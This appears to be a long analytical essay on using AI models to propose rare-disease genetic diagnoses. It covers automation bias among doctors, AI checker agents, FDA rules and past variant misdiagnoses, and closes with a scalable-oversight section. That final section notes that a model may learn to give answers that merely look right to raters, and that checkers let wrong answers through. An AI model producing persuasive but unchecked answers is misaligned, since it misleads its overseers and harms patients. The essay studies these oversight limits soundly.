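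Population frequency settled many of the worst conflicts. The project reclassified 640 supposedly disease-causing variants as benign or likely benign, 467 of them because they were too common to cause the disease. *Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* describes an Australian platform, Shariant, on which laboratories resolved discrepancies in an average of 17 days by comparing their structured evidence, even when they did not talk to each other.

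Two laboratories that agree after reading each other's reasoning provide less evidence than two that agree without reading it. *Harmonizing variant classification for return of results in the All of Us* describes how laboratories in All of Us, a US research program, resolved disputed variants. Each laboratory that reassessed a variant received the other laboratories' classifications, and if the variant stayed in dispute, the next laboratory also received the earlier one's notes and reasoning. This is a sensible way to reach one answer for a patient, but the resulting agreement is not independent confirmation. Agreement between reviewers who have both read an AI model's argument is weaker evidence for the same reason.

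### Doctors who kept trusting a wrong AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would stop trusting an AI when the evidence contradicted it. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

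The labels were meaningless. In one experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In another, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug worked equally well in both groups | Drug was useless |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
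| Gave it to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' choices helped to hide the error. On these averages, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment would have recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who counted recoveries by label would have thought the AI was right. The error shows up only when treated patients in one group are compared with treated patients in the other. A genetics team could make the same mistake by ordering more tests for the AI's top candidate than for its rivals, since nobody can find supporting evidence for a candidate without testing it.

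Some trust in the labels was reasonable in the first experiment, because a doctor who had treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other could not have ruled out a difference of up to about 28 percentage points between the groups' recovery rates. The second result is harder to excuse, because the doctors rated an ineffective drug 67.6 on average in one group and 47.2 in the other.

The task was much simpler than a diagnosis. The doctors had no patient histories or test results, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. No group saw the same labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not explicitly attributed to AI, so doctors may be deferring to labels in general. Vinas told Spichak that AI errors might be even harder to detect in rare diseases, where the evidence is poorer and uncertainty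 is higher.

### Geneticists and other specialists

Experiments on geneticists appear to be rare. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes one, in which 31 medical geneticists looked at 18 photographs of children's faces. The geneticists chose between five genetic syndromes and "unaffected", then saw an AI's prediction and answered again. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 12 and wrong on six.

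Geneticists who saw only the AI's predictions became 19.0 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 21.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Another group also saw maps of the parts of the face that had influenced the AI, and their accuracy rose by 14.6 points when it was right and fell by 20.5 when it was wrong. The maps seemed to make people less confident when the AI was wrong, but hardly changed how many correct answers they abandoned. In one error, the AI labelled a photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome as 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, with a probability of 89.5%.

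At the rates in the predictions-only group, an AI would have to be right about 53% of the time before its help did more good than harm. That figure does not apply directly to unsolved cases, where the team has no correct diagnosis to abandon and the main danger is accepting a wrong one. The geneticists also had to answer from a photograph, whereas in a clinic they could have asked for more information. The study was small and about faces, so it provides little evidence about how geneticists respond to a long written argument for a variant.

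Deference to AI has had larger effects among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

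Similarly, the Boston team first watched its model solve most of the practice cases, then reviewed candidates that mostly did not lead to a diagnosis. The reviewers knew that the second task was harder, and the final confirmation did not depend on their trust in the model. But a good record on solved cases might still make a reviewer too generous to a weak candidate.

Experience also helped in other studies. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students were the most easily misled by wrong advice about ear infections, and only doctors with at least 11 years' experience resisted it overall. These doctors were also the least likely to stick with their own mistakes when the AI was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar difference between experienced doctors and students. Xu, one of the researchers,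 explained that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence."

A geneticist with decades of experience may still be new to the disease the AI has proposed. Kyra's disease is so rare that hardly anyone could judge an explanation of it from memory. In such cases the reviewer has to rely on the sources and tests, because professional instinct is of limited use.

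### Safeguards for reviewers

The genomics staff in *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* supported automation but wanted a human check to maintain trust. Whether that check catches mistakes depends on how the team organises it.

Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal, does not reliably prevent deference. The geneticists in the photograph study answered first and still abandoned correct answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray readers who also answered before and after seeing the AI's answer, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. But recording the first answer does make the harm measurable. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final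 decision, then looking for changes from correct to incorrect.

In an unsolved case, the first judgement is usually "we don't know", so the method needs adapting. A reviewer can score the variant under the ACMG/AMP framework before reading the model's argument for it. The team could also mix the model's candidates with other variants from the same patient, without telling the reviewer which ones the model chose. If the reviewer found equally good reasons to accept these decoys, the reasons for the model's candidates would look much weaker. This would add work, since one decoy per candidate would double the number of variants to review.

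Hiding the model's confidence scores, which the Boston reviewers could see, takes less work. A reviewer may read an ambiguous paper more favorably if the candidate scored 90 than if it scored 40. A coordinator could use the scores to choose which candidates to review, then pass those on in random order without the numbers. The model's written argument would also need editing if it was worded very confidently.

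A second reviewer, as in Boston, helps most if the two reviewers do not make the same mistakes. If each accepts 20% of wrong candidates and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. But if the model's argument is persuasive enough to mislead everyone on 10% of wrong candidates, and the reviewers err independently on the rest, both will accept about 11%, even though each still accepts 20% overall. Reviewers can reduce these shared errors by working separately, starting from different evidence and recording their conclusions before they talk.

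A team can also state in advance what would count against a candidate. Before testing the girl's family, it could have written that an affected brother without the variant would be strong evidence against it. Without such a rule, someone could later dismiss him as a phenocopy. That is sometimes correct, so the rule should prompt a careful review rather than automatic rejection. The doctors in the drug experiments might have done better with a rule to ignore the labels if treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

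### AI models as checkers

Some diagnostic systems use another AI agent to check the proposed answer. In CausalOdyssey, a program first looks for hallmark features of the disease that are missing from the patient's record, and for recorded features that the disease doesn't predict. It also checks whether the biological pathways cited for the disease involve the right genes. A language model reads the results and decides whether to confirm, flag or refute the diagnosis. These counts for 1,108 patients come from the published percentages:

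| Verdict | Diagnoses | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 638 | 328 | 310 | 51.4% |
| Flag | 330 | 51 | 279 | 15.5% |
| Refute | 140 | 17 | 123 | 12.1% |

A refutation from the checker cuts the odds that a diagnosis is right to about a quarter, while a confirmation roughly doubles them. But the checker confirmed 310 of the 712 wrong diagnoses (44%). A team that dropped every diagnosis the checker did not confirm would avoid 402 wrong diagnoses and lose 68 right ones.

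When the designer replaced the language model's judgement with fixed rules applied to the same program findings, the check became much worse at picking out errors. Of the diagnoses the rules confirmed, 52.7% were right, as were 27.5% of those they refuted. CausalOdyssey uses Gemma 4 26B both to produce the diagnosis and to check it, so this is some evidence that a model can usefully check its own answers. The designer did not test whether a different model would do better.

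The checker and the diagnosing agent also use the same database of disease features, so an incomplete entry can lead both to make the same mistake. The 37% match between patients and the database suggests that most of a typical patient's features would look "unexpected" even if the diagnosis were correct. The database can also make tests look too easy. For 199 of the 370 patients in one test collection, its description of the correct disease cites the paper that reported that patient.

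Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe Hygieia, the system they developed, in *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization*. Hygieia uses models from two companies. GPT-5 proposes a diagnosis, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether it is correct. If Claude disagrees, GPT-5 tries again until Claude agrees or the system reaches its limit. If it reaches the limit, the system returns a final answer without another check. Liu and colleagues chose a different model for the checker to reduce bias, and they report that including the checker improved the results. Their main results measure the accuracy of the whole system, not how often the checker approves a wrong diagnosis.

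Repeated attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose a checker approves 44% of wrong diagnoses, as in CausalOdyssey, and the diagnosing model never produces the right one. If the checker's errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of approving a wrong diagnosis within three attempts. A clinician who sees only the approved answer would not know that earlier answers were rejected, so the system should show how many attempts it made.

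Two models that learned from the same papers can make the same errors. Researchers once believed that the CFTR variant p.Ile148Thr caused cystic fibrosis, and two models trained on their papers at the time would probably have made the same mistake. In Hygieia, the model that checks a diagnosis also reads the information retrieved for the model that made it, so a misleading article can influence both. A checker is more likely to notice an error if it has evidence the first model lacked, such as the original sequence reads or a relative's test result.

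Simple programs can check narrower claims more strictly. CausalOdyssey's summaries may mention only genes, diseases and features found in the system's record of the case. Only 279 of 1,122 summaries written by the language model passed this test, and the system replaced the rest with a standard template. A summary that passes matches the record, but the diagnosis in that record can still be wrong.

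### What US regulators require

US law treats software for diagnosing disease as a medical device, but exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on this exemption from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
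2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published studies.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion seems to describe what the Boston reviewers did, but software like theirs would not meet the first. FDA (2026) counts genetic sequences, including already filtered lists of variants, as patterns. Software that interprets the clinical relevance of those variants is therefore a device, even if it explains its output well. It is not banned, but it is subject to FDA oversight. OpenAI says its study does not endorse using its models for diagnosis, but a company that sold the same workflow for that purpose would apparently be selling a device.

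A program that works only from a patient's symptoms and ordinary test results could still qualify. For the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that the developer state who should use the software and for which patients, list the information it needs, and explain in plain language how it was built and tested. The output should also show how the recommendation applies to the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. One of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases to recommend follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion partly because it does not show which variables most influenced its recommendation. A language model may have trouble meeting that standard because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its answer.

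Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not defined "time critical". A program that suggests diagnoses for newborns in intensive care, where a team may need an answer within a day, may or may not count as time critical.

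FDA's guidance links automation bias mainly to a lack of time and information. More time and information should help, but may not be enough. In the drug experiments, the doctors saw the result of each of their decisions, and on average they still believed that a useless drug worked.

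## Diagnoses that passed the checks and were wrong

The best-documented errors in genetic diagnosis date from before AI models began proposing candidates. People found the variants, but they relied on many of the checks that teams now apply to AI proposals: rarity in the population, family testing, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Each of these checks has led people to accept a wrong diagnosis or miss a correct one.

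### Heart variants common in Black Americans

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, affects about 1 in 500 people and can kill young athletes. Between 2005 and 2007, a laboratory in Boston told seven patients that they had one of two variants, in the TNNI3 or MYBPC3 gene, that it classified as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic for the disease. It later reclassified both variants as benign. Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) reviewed the laboratory's records for *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* and found that all seven patients were of African or unspecified ancestry. Five of the seven already had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, so for them the mistake was about its cause.

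The variants had passed a check for rarity. The researchers who first linked them to the disease had compared patients with healthy controls, but had only 85 controls for the TNNI3 variant and 100 for the MYBPC3 one, and neither study explicitly included Black people. The MYBPC3 variant is on 1.57% of gene copies in Black Americans and 0.012% in white Americans. Among 100 controls, who have 200 copies of the gene, the chance that nobody carries the variant is about 98% if they are all white and about 4% if they are all Black.

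The error became clear when researchers sequenced 6,503 Americans, about a third of them Black. Manrai and colleagues found that five variants thought to cause the disease were far too common to do so, each carried by 2.9% to 27.1% of Black Americans. Even if every Black patient with the disease had the rarest of the five, at most about 7% of that variant's carriers would be ill.

A false result like this can harm a whole family. Relatives who carry the variant may have years of unnecessary heart scans and give up sport. Relatives who don't carry it may stop having scans even though they could have inherited the real cause, which is still unknown. The records did not show what happened to these families, or whether anyone contacted them after the reclassification.

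Much larger databases have since made this mistake less likely. With 66 controls of Mexican ancestry, researchers had only a 48% chance of spotting a harmless variant found on 0.5% of gene copies. With the 5,203 people of African ancestry in a later database, they were almost certain to spot one even at 0.1%. But in 2016 the Human Gene Mutation Database, a widely used catalogue, still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing, despite the evidence against them. An AI model that cited such an entry would be using a real source to support a false claim.

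The catalogue had many other errors of this kind. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* describes two early studies of healthy adults, most of whom had two copies of several variants that the catalogue listed as causes of early-onset recessive disease. Both databases have become more accurate since.

### A family with the wrong heart disease

In long QT syndrome, the heart takes too long to recharge between beats, which can cause a fatal rhythm. After a 13-year-old boy died suddenly, doctors tested his brother and found a variant in KCNQ1, a gene with an established link to the syndrome. In *Genotyping “Surrogates” Misdiagnoses Deadly Heart Condition*, Grens calls this surrogate testing, because a relative stands in for the person who died. Doctors implanted a defibrillator in the brother and told more than 20 relatives they had the syndrome, according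 to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges*.

The doctors were using the variant to decide which relatives had the syndrome, so the variant and the diagnosis were bound to match throughout the family. Testing so many relatives therefore could not have exposed the error, though it may have looked like confirmation.

The family went to the Mayo Clinic for a second opinion. None of the relatives who came had symptoms, and their heart tracings were normal both at rest and on a treadmill. Some people with a genuine long QT variant have normal tracings, so one healthy carrier would have proved little. Several healthy carriers are much harder to explain, because if half of true carriers had normal results, the chance of six in a row would be under 2%.

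The Mayo team then sequenced the dead boy's own DNA. He had died of a heart muscle disease caused by a different variant, which nobody else in the family had. By then his brother's defibrillator had delivered two unnecessary shocks. Michael Ackerman, the cardiologist who led the work, concluded that doctors should establish what is wrong with a patient and the family before interpreting their genes.

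Many other people have been wrongly diagnosed with long QT syndrome. Ackerman said that 40% of the patients who came to the Mayo Clinic with that diagnosis left without it. MDedge's *Long QT syndrome overdiagnosis persists* reports a lower figure from a later study, in which his team reversed the diagnosis in 290 of 1,841 patients (16%). Misleading genetic results were one of five causes. Patients who seek a second opinion are more likely than others to have a doubtful diagnosis, so neither figure gives the error rate for all patients.

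Genetic diagnoses are especially hard to verify after a sudden death because nobody can examine the patient. *Long QT molecular autopsy in sudden unexplained death in the young* describes genetic testing after 128 such deaths in New Zealand. Laboratories found likely pathogenic variants in 27 cases, but after further research and examinations of relatives, the evidence still supported the variant in only 13. More than half of the patients in the Boston AI study had died suddenly, so any candidate the model proposed for them was hard to verify for the same reason.

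### The SCN1A report that did not reach the neurologist

In another case, a laboratory called a variant uncertain and later decided it was pathogenic. The patient was a boy in South Carolina whose seizures began at about four months old. These facts come from *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020), the ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina ended his mother's lawsuit.

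In August 2006 the boy's neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy usually caused by variants in SCN1A. That December he added carbamazepine, which doctors are supposed to avoid in Dravet syndrome. He knew this, but other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was still unconfirmed. A geneticist in Atlanta ordered several tests, including an SCN1A test. Before the SCN1A result arrived, the geneticist made a preliminary diagnosis of a mitochondrial disease, a disorder of how cells produce energy.

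On June 30, 2007, the laboratory, Athena Diagnostics, reported an SCN1A variant of unknown significance. It sent the report to the geneticist, who did not remember reading it. There is no evidence that the report reached the neurologist, who kept increasing the carbamazepine. The boy died after a seizure in January 2008. His mother, Amy Williams, first saw the report in 2014, when a genetic counsellor requested it from Athena. The laboratory had moved the variant to its list of disease-causing changes in 2009 but did not issue a revised report until January 2015.

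Williams sued Athena and its owner, Quest Diagnostics, in 2016. Her lawyers argued that the laboratory should have called the variant pathogenic in 2007. Two papers had already linked it to Dravet syndrome, and Athena's own staff had co-written one of them. The laboratory replied that both papers described the same patient and that nobody had confirmed who the patient's father was, so the variant might have been inherited rather than de novo. An outside expert for the laboratory agreed that "uncertain" was a reasonable classification.

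This was a fair reason for caution. But one of Athena's witnesses testified that the laboratory had waited for a 2010 paper confirming the father, while its internal list dates the change to April 2009. An expert for Williams said the list cited only evidence available before the boy's test.

The federal court asked the South Carolina Supreme Court whether a genetic testing laboratory counts as a health care provider (Justia, *Williams v. Quest*, 2018), and the state court decided that it does. A six-year limit on malpractice claims therefore applied, and Williams had sued more than eight years after the report. Her remaining argument was that Athena's failure to update a database was a clerical error rather than malpractice.

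In November 2020 the judge ruled for the laboratory without a trial. Because nothing showed that the neurologist had received the report, Williams could not prove that its wording had affected the treatment. The judge also found that no reasonable jury could conclude that the classification was wrong, or that any mistake was merely clerical. The ruling did not settle whether carbamazepine caused the boy's death, although an expert for Williams thought it probably had.

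In *What A Mess* (2020), a commentary on The DNA Exchange, the genetic counsellor Robert Resta accepts that most specialists defended the "uncertain" label. His stronger criticism is that the report mentioned an "absence of published studies" when some existed. If the report had described the earlier patient and had reached the neurologist, he could have considered that case alongside his own suspicion of Dravet syndrome. A doctor cannot tell from a label such as "uncertain" whether the probability is 15% or 85%.

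The case did not create a duty for laboratories to keep checking old results. *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic*, a review of testing for an inherited cancer syndrome, notes that laboratories do not routinely recheck variants they have already classified. It suggests that doctors consider asking for a reassessment after three to five years, but the boy died about six months after his report.

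### Twenty genes that lost their evidence

Brugada syndrome is another inherited cause of sudden death from an abnormal heart rhythm. By 2017, accredited laboratories were offering tests for it covering up to 23 genes. In *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death*, Hosseini, Kim and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 of those genes. Three teams worked separately, taking about 15 hours per gene, and all three rated the evidence for 20 genes as limited. A panel of nine specialists then voted unanimously to classify those 20 links as disputed, which left SCN5A as the only gene with definitive evidence.

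Researchers had proposed 19 of the 20 genes because the genes' known functions made them plausible causes. They looked for rare variants in patients' copies of those genes and found some, as they would have in most genes. In 13 cases, the original paper showed neither that the variant was inherited along with the disease in a family nor that patients had more rare variants in the gene than healthy people did.

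Laboratory experiments seemed to support many of the links. One variant in the KCNJ8 gene doubled an electrical current in cells, but about 1 in 250 people carry the variant, while only about 1 in 2,000 have Brugada syndrome. Even if the variant caused every case, at least seven out of eight carriers would not have the syndrome. The experiment had detected a real change in the current, but it used cells that did not come from the heart, and nobody had tested enough harmless variants to know whether a change of that size mattered.

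Family evidence failed for some of the other genes. The original paper on CACNB2 described a variant that had followed the disease through six transmissions, which would normally multiply the odds that the variant was the cause by 64. The reviewers noticed that one affected relative did not carry the variant. For GPD1L, researchers had traced the disease to a stretch of about 24 million letters of DNA but had sequenced only some of the genes in it, so the real cause could have been in one of the others.

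Even when a gene does cause a disease, a rare variant in it may be harmless. In one comparison, 20.4% of patients and 2.4% of healthy people had rare SCN5A variants. If patients have harmless variants at the same rate as everyone else, about 12% of the rare SCN5A variants found in patients are there by chance. That fits an estimate, cited by Hosseini and colleagues, that researchers wrongly blamed 10 to 20% of the early SCN5A variants for the disease.

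Nobody has counted the patients harmed by these tests. In ClinVar, 6% of the variants that clinical laboratories had classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for Brugada syndrome were in the disputed genes, so some families had probably received false results. A positive result can lead to a defibrillator, or to tests for relatives who have no symptoms. Hosseini and colleagues recommend that doctors routinely test only SCN5A. This leaves many patients without an answer. *Brugada Syndrome*, a later review, attributes only about a fifth of cases to damaging SCN5A variants.

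A similar review of long QT syndrome, *An International, Multicentered, Evidence-Based Reappraisal of Genes*, found limited or disputed evidence for nine of 17 genes. "Disputed" means the published evidence is too weak, so better studies could still link some of these genes to the disease. Before the reviews, an AI model could have cited genuine papers, laboratory experiments and the use of tests by accredited laboratories to support any of the 20 disputed Brugada genes. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of the citations would have found little to object to.

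### Which way uncertain variants move

Of the uncertain variants that laboratories reclassify, 75 to 95% move towards benign, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). Many other variants remain uncertain, so this figure does not apply to all uncertain variants.

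Reclassifying a variant usually takes years. In *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, a study of people at risk of breast cancer, it took an average of 2.6 years for white participants and 3.3 years for both Black and Asian participants. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The direction depends on which variants people choose to review and what new evidence they have. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* rescored 72 variants in the gene for Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, using the newer rules for family and phenotype evidence. The team had first divided most of them by how close they were to likely pathogenic:

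| Starting group | Variants | Moved to pathogenic or likely pathogenic | Stayed uncertain | Moved to likely benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 25 (78%) | 6 | 1 |
| Middle | 25 | 15 (60%) | 7 | 3 |
| Low | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 | 8 |

Of the 53 variants in these groups that changed class, 41 (77%) moved towards pathogenic, roughly the reverse of the usual pattern. Marfan syndrome has distinctive features, and the newer rules give them more weight.

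More worryingly, a prediction program can also produce mostly upward changes. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* applied a classifier to 40,894 uncertain variants in cancer genes. The classifier moved 47.4% to pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 21.9% to benign or likely benign, so about 68% of its changes were upward, compared with only 5 to 25% in the record the ACMG cites.

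The paper says the proportion is high because the variants came mostly from patients tested for hereditary cancer, who are more likely than others to have damaging variants. This explanation seems insufficient, because much of the ACMG's record also comes from patients having genetic tests, including tests for hereditary cancer. The classifier may have found some pathogenic variants that laboratories have not yet recognised, but a clinic should not treat its upward changes as diagnoses until someone checks its predictions against new evidence.

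### What the ACMG now advises

About a third of reports from multigene panels include an uncertain variant. Mighton and colleagues warn that a doctor may mistake such a variant for the cause of a patient's condition and give the wrong care, or dismiss one that is the cause. Uncertain results can also distress patients and take up a lot of staff time.

The statement advises laboratories to report uncertain variants when the gene could explain a patient's symptoms, but generally to leave them out when the person has no symptoms, because the variant is then less likely to be harmful. Nearly all the AI proposals discussed so far concern people with symptoms. A model that searched the genomes of healthy people would produce many more false alarms, even with equally good evidence.

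Mighton and colleagues also want laboratories to divide uncertain variants into low, middle and high groups, and to state in each report which further test could resolve the uncertainty. In the SCN1A case, the report could have suggested testing the boy's parents. They also want laboratories to update their reports when a variant's class changes. The statement is voluntary, however, and Mighton and colleagues acknowledge that many laboratories and clinics lack the staff to follow up every variant.

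### Rejecting the right answer

A team can also fail by rejecting a correct candidate or by ending the search too early. In the SCN1A case, the doctors in Atlanta attributed the boy's illness to a mitochondrial defect. Two weeks after the SCN1A report, one of them wrote that the defect caused his problems and that only the gene behind it had yet to be found. She later testified that she had never seen the report. Once a team has an explanation, it has less reason to look for an overdue result that might contradict it.

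A weak genetic finding can displace a better diagnosis. Norton Healthcare's *Genetic testing reveals new diagnosis for patient* describes a patient whose doctors had diagnosed CPVT, a disorder in which exercise or strong emotion can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. In 2002 a research laboratory found a rare variant in KCNE1, a gene then linked to long QT syndrome, and the doctors changed the diagnosis to match. Research laboratories at that time often read only part of RYR2, the main gene for CPVT, so they could easily have missed a variant there. Later testing changed the diagnosis again. The patient took the same drug, propranolol, under both earlier diagnoses, which may have limited the harm to her, but her relatives could still have been tested for the wrong variant.

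A patient's second disease is easy to miss for a similar reason. Reanalysis programs mostly take unsolved cases, so a case with one correct diagnosis may never be reanalyzed. The Boston team found its missed second diagnosis only because it had run the model on solved cases for practice.

A team can also reject a variant for good reasons and still be wrong, because nobody has yet linked the gene to the disease. If a geneticist had noticed Kyra's HSPB8 variant in 2010, they would have found papers linking the gene to a nerve disease that did not match her symptoms. It would have been reasonable to reject the variant then, but not to leave it rejected after researchers described the muscle disease in 2016.

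The ACMG statement offers some protection against such errors. It advises laboratories to report an uncertain variant in a gene with no established link to disease if the gene is a strong candidate and some evidence implicates the variant itself, such as its being de novo. The laboratory should label the variant clearly so that nobody mistakes it for one in a known disease gene.

Under another part of the statement, a laboratory may leave a patient's only uncertain variant in a recessive disease gene out of the report unless the gene matches the symptoms very well. This avoids many useless findings, since everyone carries such variants. But it could also lose a correct answer, because a second variant may be present but undetected, especially if it is deep inside an intron, like the one in the NBAS patient.

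### Why mistakes with AI proposals would be hard to see

The published accounts of the Boston study do not mention any diagnosis that the team later withdrew, or any rejected candidate that later proved correct. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the study appeared in June 2026 and laboratories often take years to reclassify a variant.

The number of diagnoses is also small. A variant at the threshold for likely pathogenic has a 10% chance of being harmless. If each of the 18 diagnoses had a 10% chance of being wrong, there would still be a 15% chance that all of them were right. One or two errors could go unnoticed, because the patients have left the list of unsolved cases and their diseases are so rare that few doctors could recognise a mismatch. Another laboratory may never see the same variant. Mighton and colleagues note that 78% of the more than 4 million variants in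 ClinVar were submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have been found in just one person.

Wrongful rejections are even harder to find, because nobody would learn of them unless a later review proposed the same candidate again. If the Boston reviewers were wrong about one in 200 of the estimated 730 to 2,240 candidates that did not become part of a diagnosis, they missed about four to 11 correct answers, which is a lot compared with 18 diagnoses.

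A hospital could make both kinds of error easier to find by keeping every candidate, the reason for accepting or rejecting it, and the evidence available on that date. If a reviewer rejected a variant because its gene had no known disease, software could bring it back when someone publishes a link. If a diagnosis depended on a variant being absent from a population database, software could check each new release. This would not catch every mistake, but it would have helped with several of these:

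| Failure | Check that should have caught it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless TNNI3 and MYBPC3 variants reported as causes of heart disease | Frequency in the population | Small control groups without enough Black people |
| More than 20 relatives wrongly told they had long QT syndrome | Examination of the family, and a test of the dead boy's own DNA | Doctors tested his brother and diagnosed relatives from the variant |
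| KCNJ8 variant blamed for Brugada syndrome | Functional test with harmless controls, and frequency in the population | Researchers had not validated the test, and large databases did not exist yet |
| CACNB2 variant blamed for Brugada syndrome | Family testing | The original paper did not give enough weight to an affected relative without the variant |
| GPD1L variant blamed for Brugada syndrome | Sequencing of the whole linked region | Researchers read only some of the genes |
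| SCN1A variant left as uncertain, and the report not acted on | Review of the literature, and communication between doctors | Experts disagreed about the evidence, and no one can show that the neurologist received the report |
| CPVT diagnosis changed to long QT syndrome | Fit between the disease and the patient | Doctors gave a KCNE1 variant more weight than the symptoms |
| Second disease missed in a solved Boston case | Search for features the first diagnosis leaves unexplained | The team had concentrated on one variant |
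| Variant rejected before anyone links its gene to the disease | Reanalysis | Nobody returns to the rejected candidate |

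## What the workflow shows about overseeing AI that exceeds its overseer

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot do or judge well unaided. During training, developers have people or other AI models rate a model's answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters cannot recognise a wrong answer, they may reward it, and the model may learn to produce answers that only look right. After training, people face the same difficulty when they must decide whether to act on an answer they could not have produced.

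Much of the hope for solving this rests on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check in seconds that 83 × 97 works. They would not have to trust whoever suggested the numbers or know how that person found them.

### The argument from genetics

Clinical genetics seems to show that people can do this with AI on a problem that matters. The argument goes:

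1. The team could not find the diagnosis.
2. The team can test a proposed diagnosis by means that do not rely on the AI.
3. Therefore, the team can oversee an AI that is better than the team at finding diagnoses.

In most of the Boston cases, the team "could not" find the diagnosis only in a weak sense. Other clinicians had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, and public databases listed several of the variants as disease-causing. Brownstein told OpenAI, "The bottleneck is time." A skeptic could fairly say that the study shows specialists checking a fast assistant, which is much less surprising than checking one more capable than they are.

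Lack of time still counts as an oversight problem. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines scalable oversight to include tasks that people struggle to evaluate because of expertise, cost or time. But a team that only lacked time can check the answer with the skills it would have used to find it, while a team that lacked the insight may not have the skills to check it.

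The two Boston cases that come closest to real insight are the 22q11.2 deletion, which the model inferred from a run of bad data, and the S1PR1 hypothesis about vitiligo. Sequencing confirmed the deletion, but the S1PR1 hypothesis has not yet been tested experimentally, which leaves only one confirmed case to support a general argument.

Researchers could directly test whether specialists can verify diagnoses they could not reach themselves. They could remove the answers from another hospital's solved cases, give specialists plenty of time to diagnose them, and keep only the cases the specialists failed to solve. For each of these cases, they could then show the same specialists the correct diagnosis mixed with wrong ones, each with a convincing argument written by a model, and let them order any tests they wanted. The researchers would then count how many correct and how many wrong diagnoses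 the specialists accepted.

The claim about independent tests holds up better, though not equally well for every part of a diagnosis. A laboratory can show that a variant is present without using anything the model wrote. It can often show that the variant does damage, if it has enough control variants. Evidence that the gene causes the disease comes from other patients, and the team may learn about them from the same papers the model read. Whether the disease explains this patient's illness is largely a matter of judgement, which a persuasive argument can influence. The DNA result was correct even in the family wrongly told they had long QT syndrome.

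Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too broad. The checks apply only to diagnoses the model proposes, so they cannot reveal any it leaves out. If the model had recognised the right variant in 30 of the 376 cases but listed it in only 18, the reviewers would have seen the same 18. A team could estimate how often this happens by hiding solved cases among the unsolved ones and counting the known answers the model misses. Without that test, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a team can decide whether to accept a particular answer from an AI that is better than the team at finding answers. That ability is still very useful, since a wrong diagnosis mostly does harm after someone accepts it.

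### How many wrong answers get through

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a similar rule for anyone reviewing a single model's answer. The reviewer accepts the answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. The model's skill at arguing does not affect the decision.

The reliability of such a system depends on three numbers:

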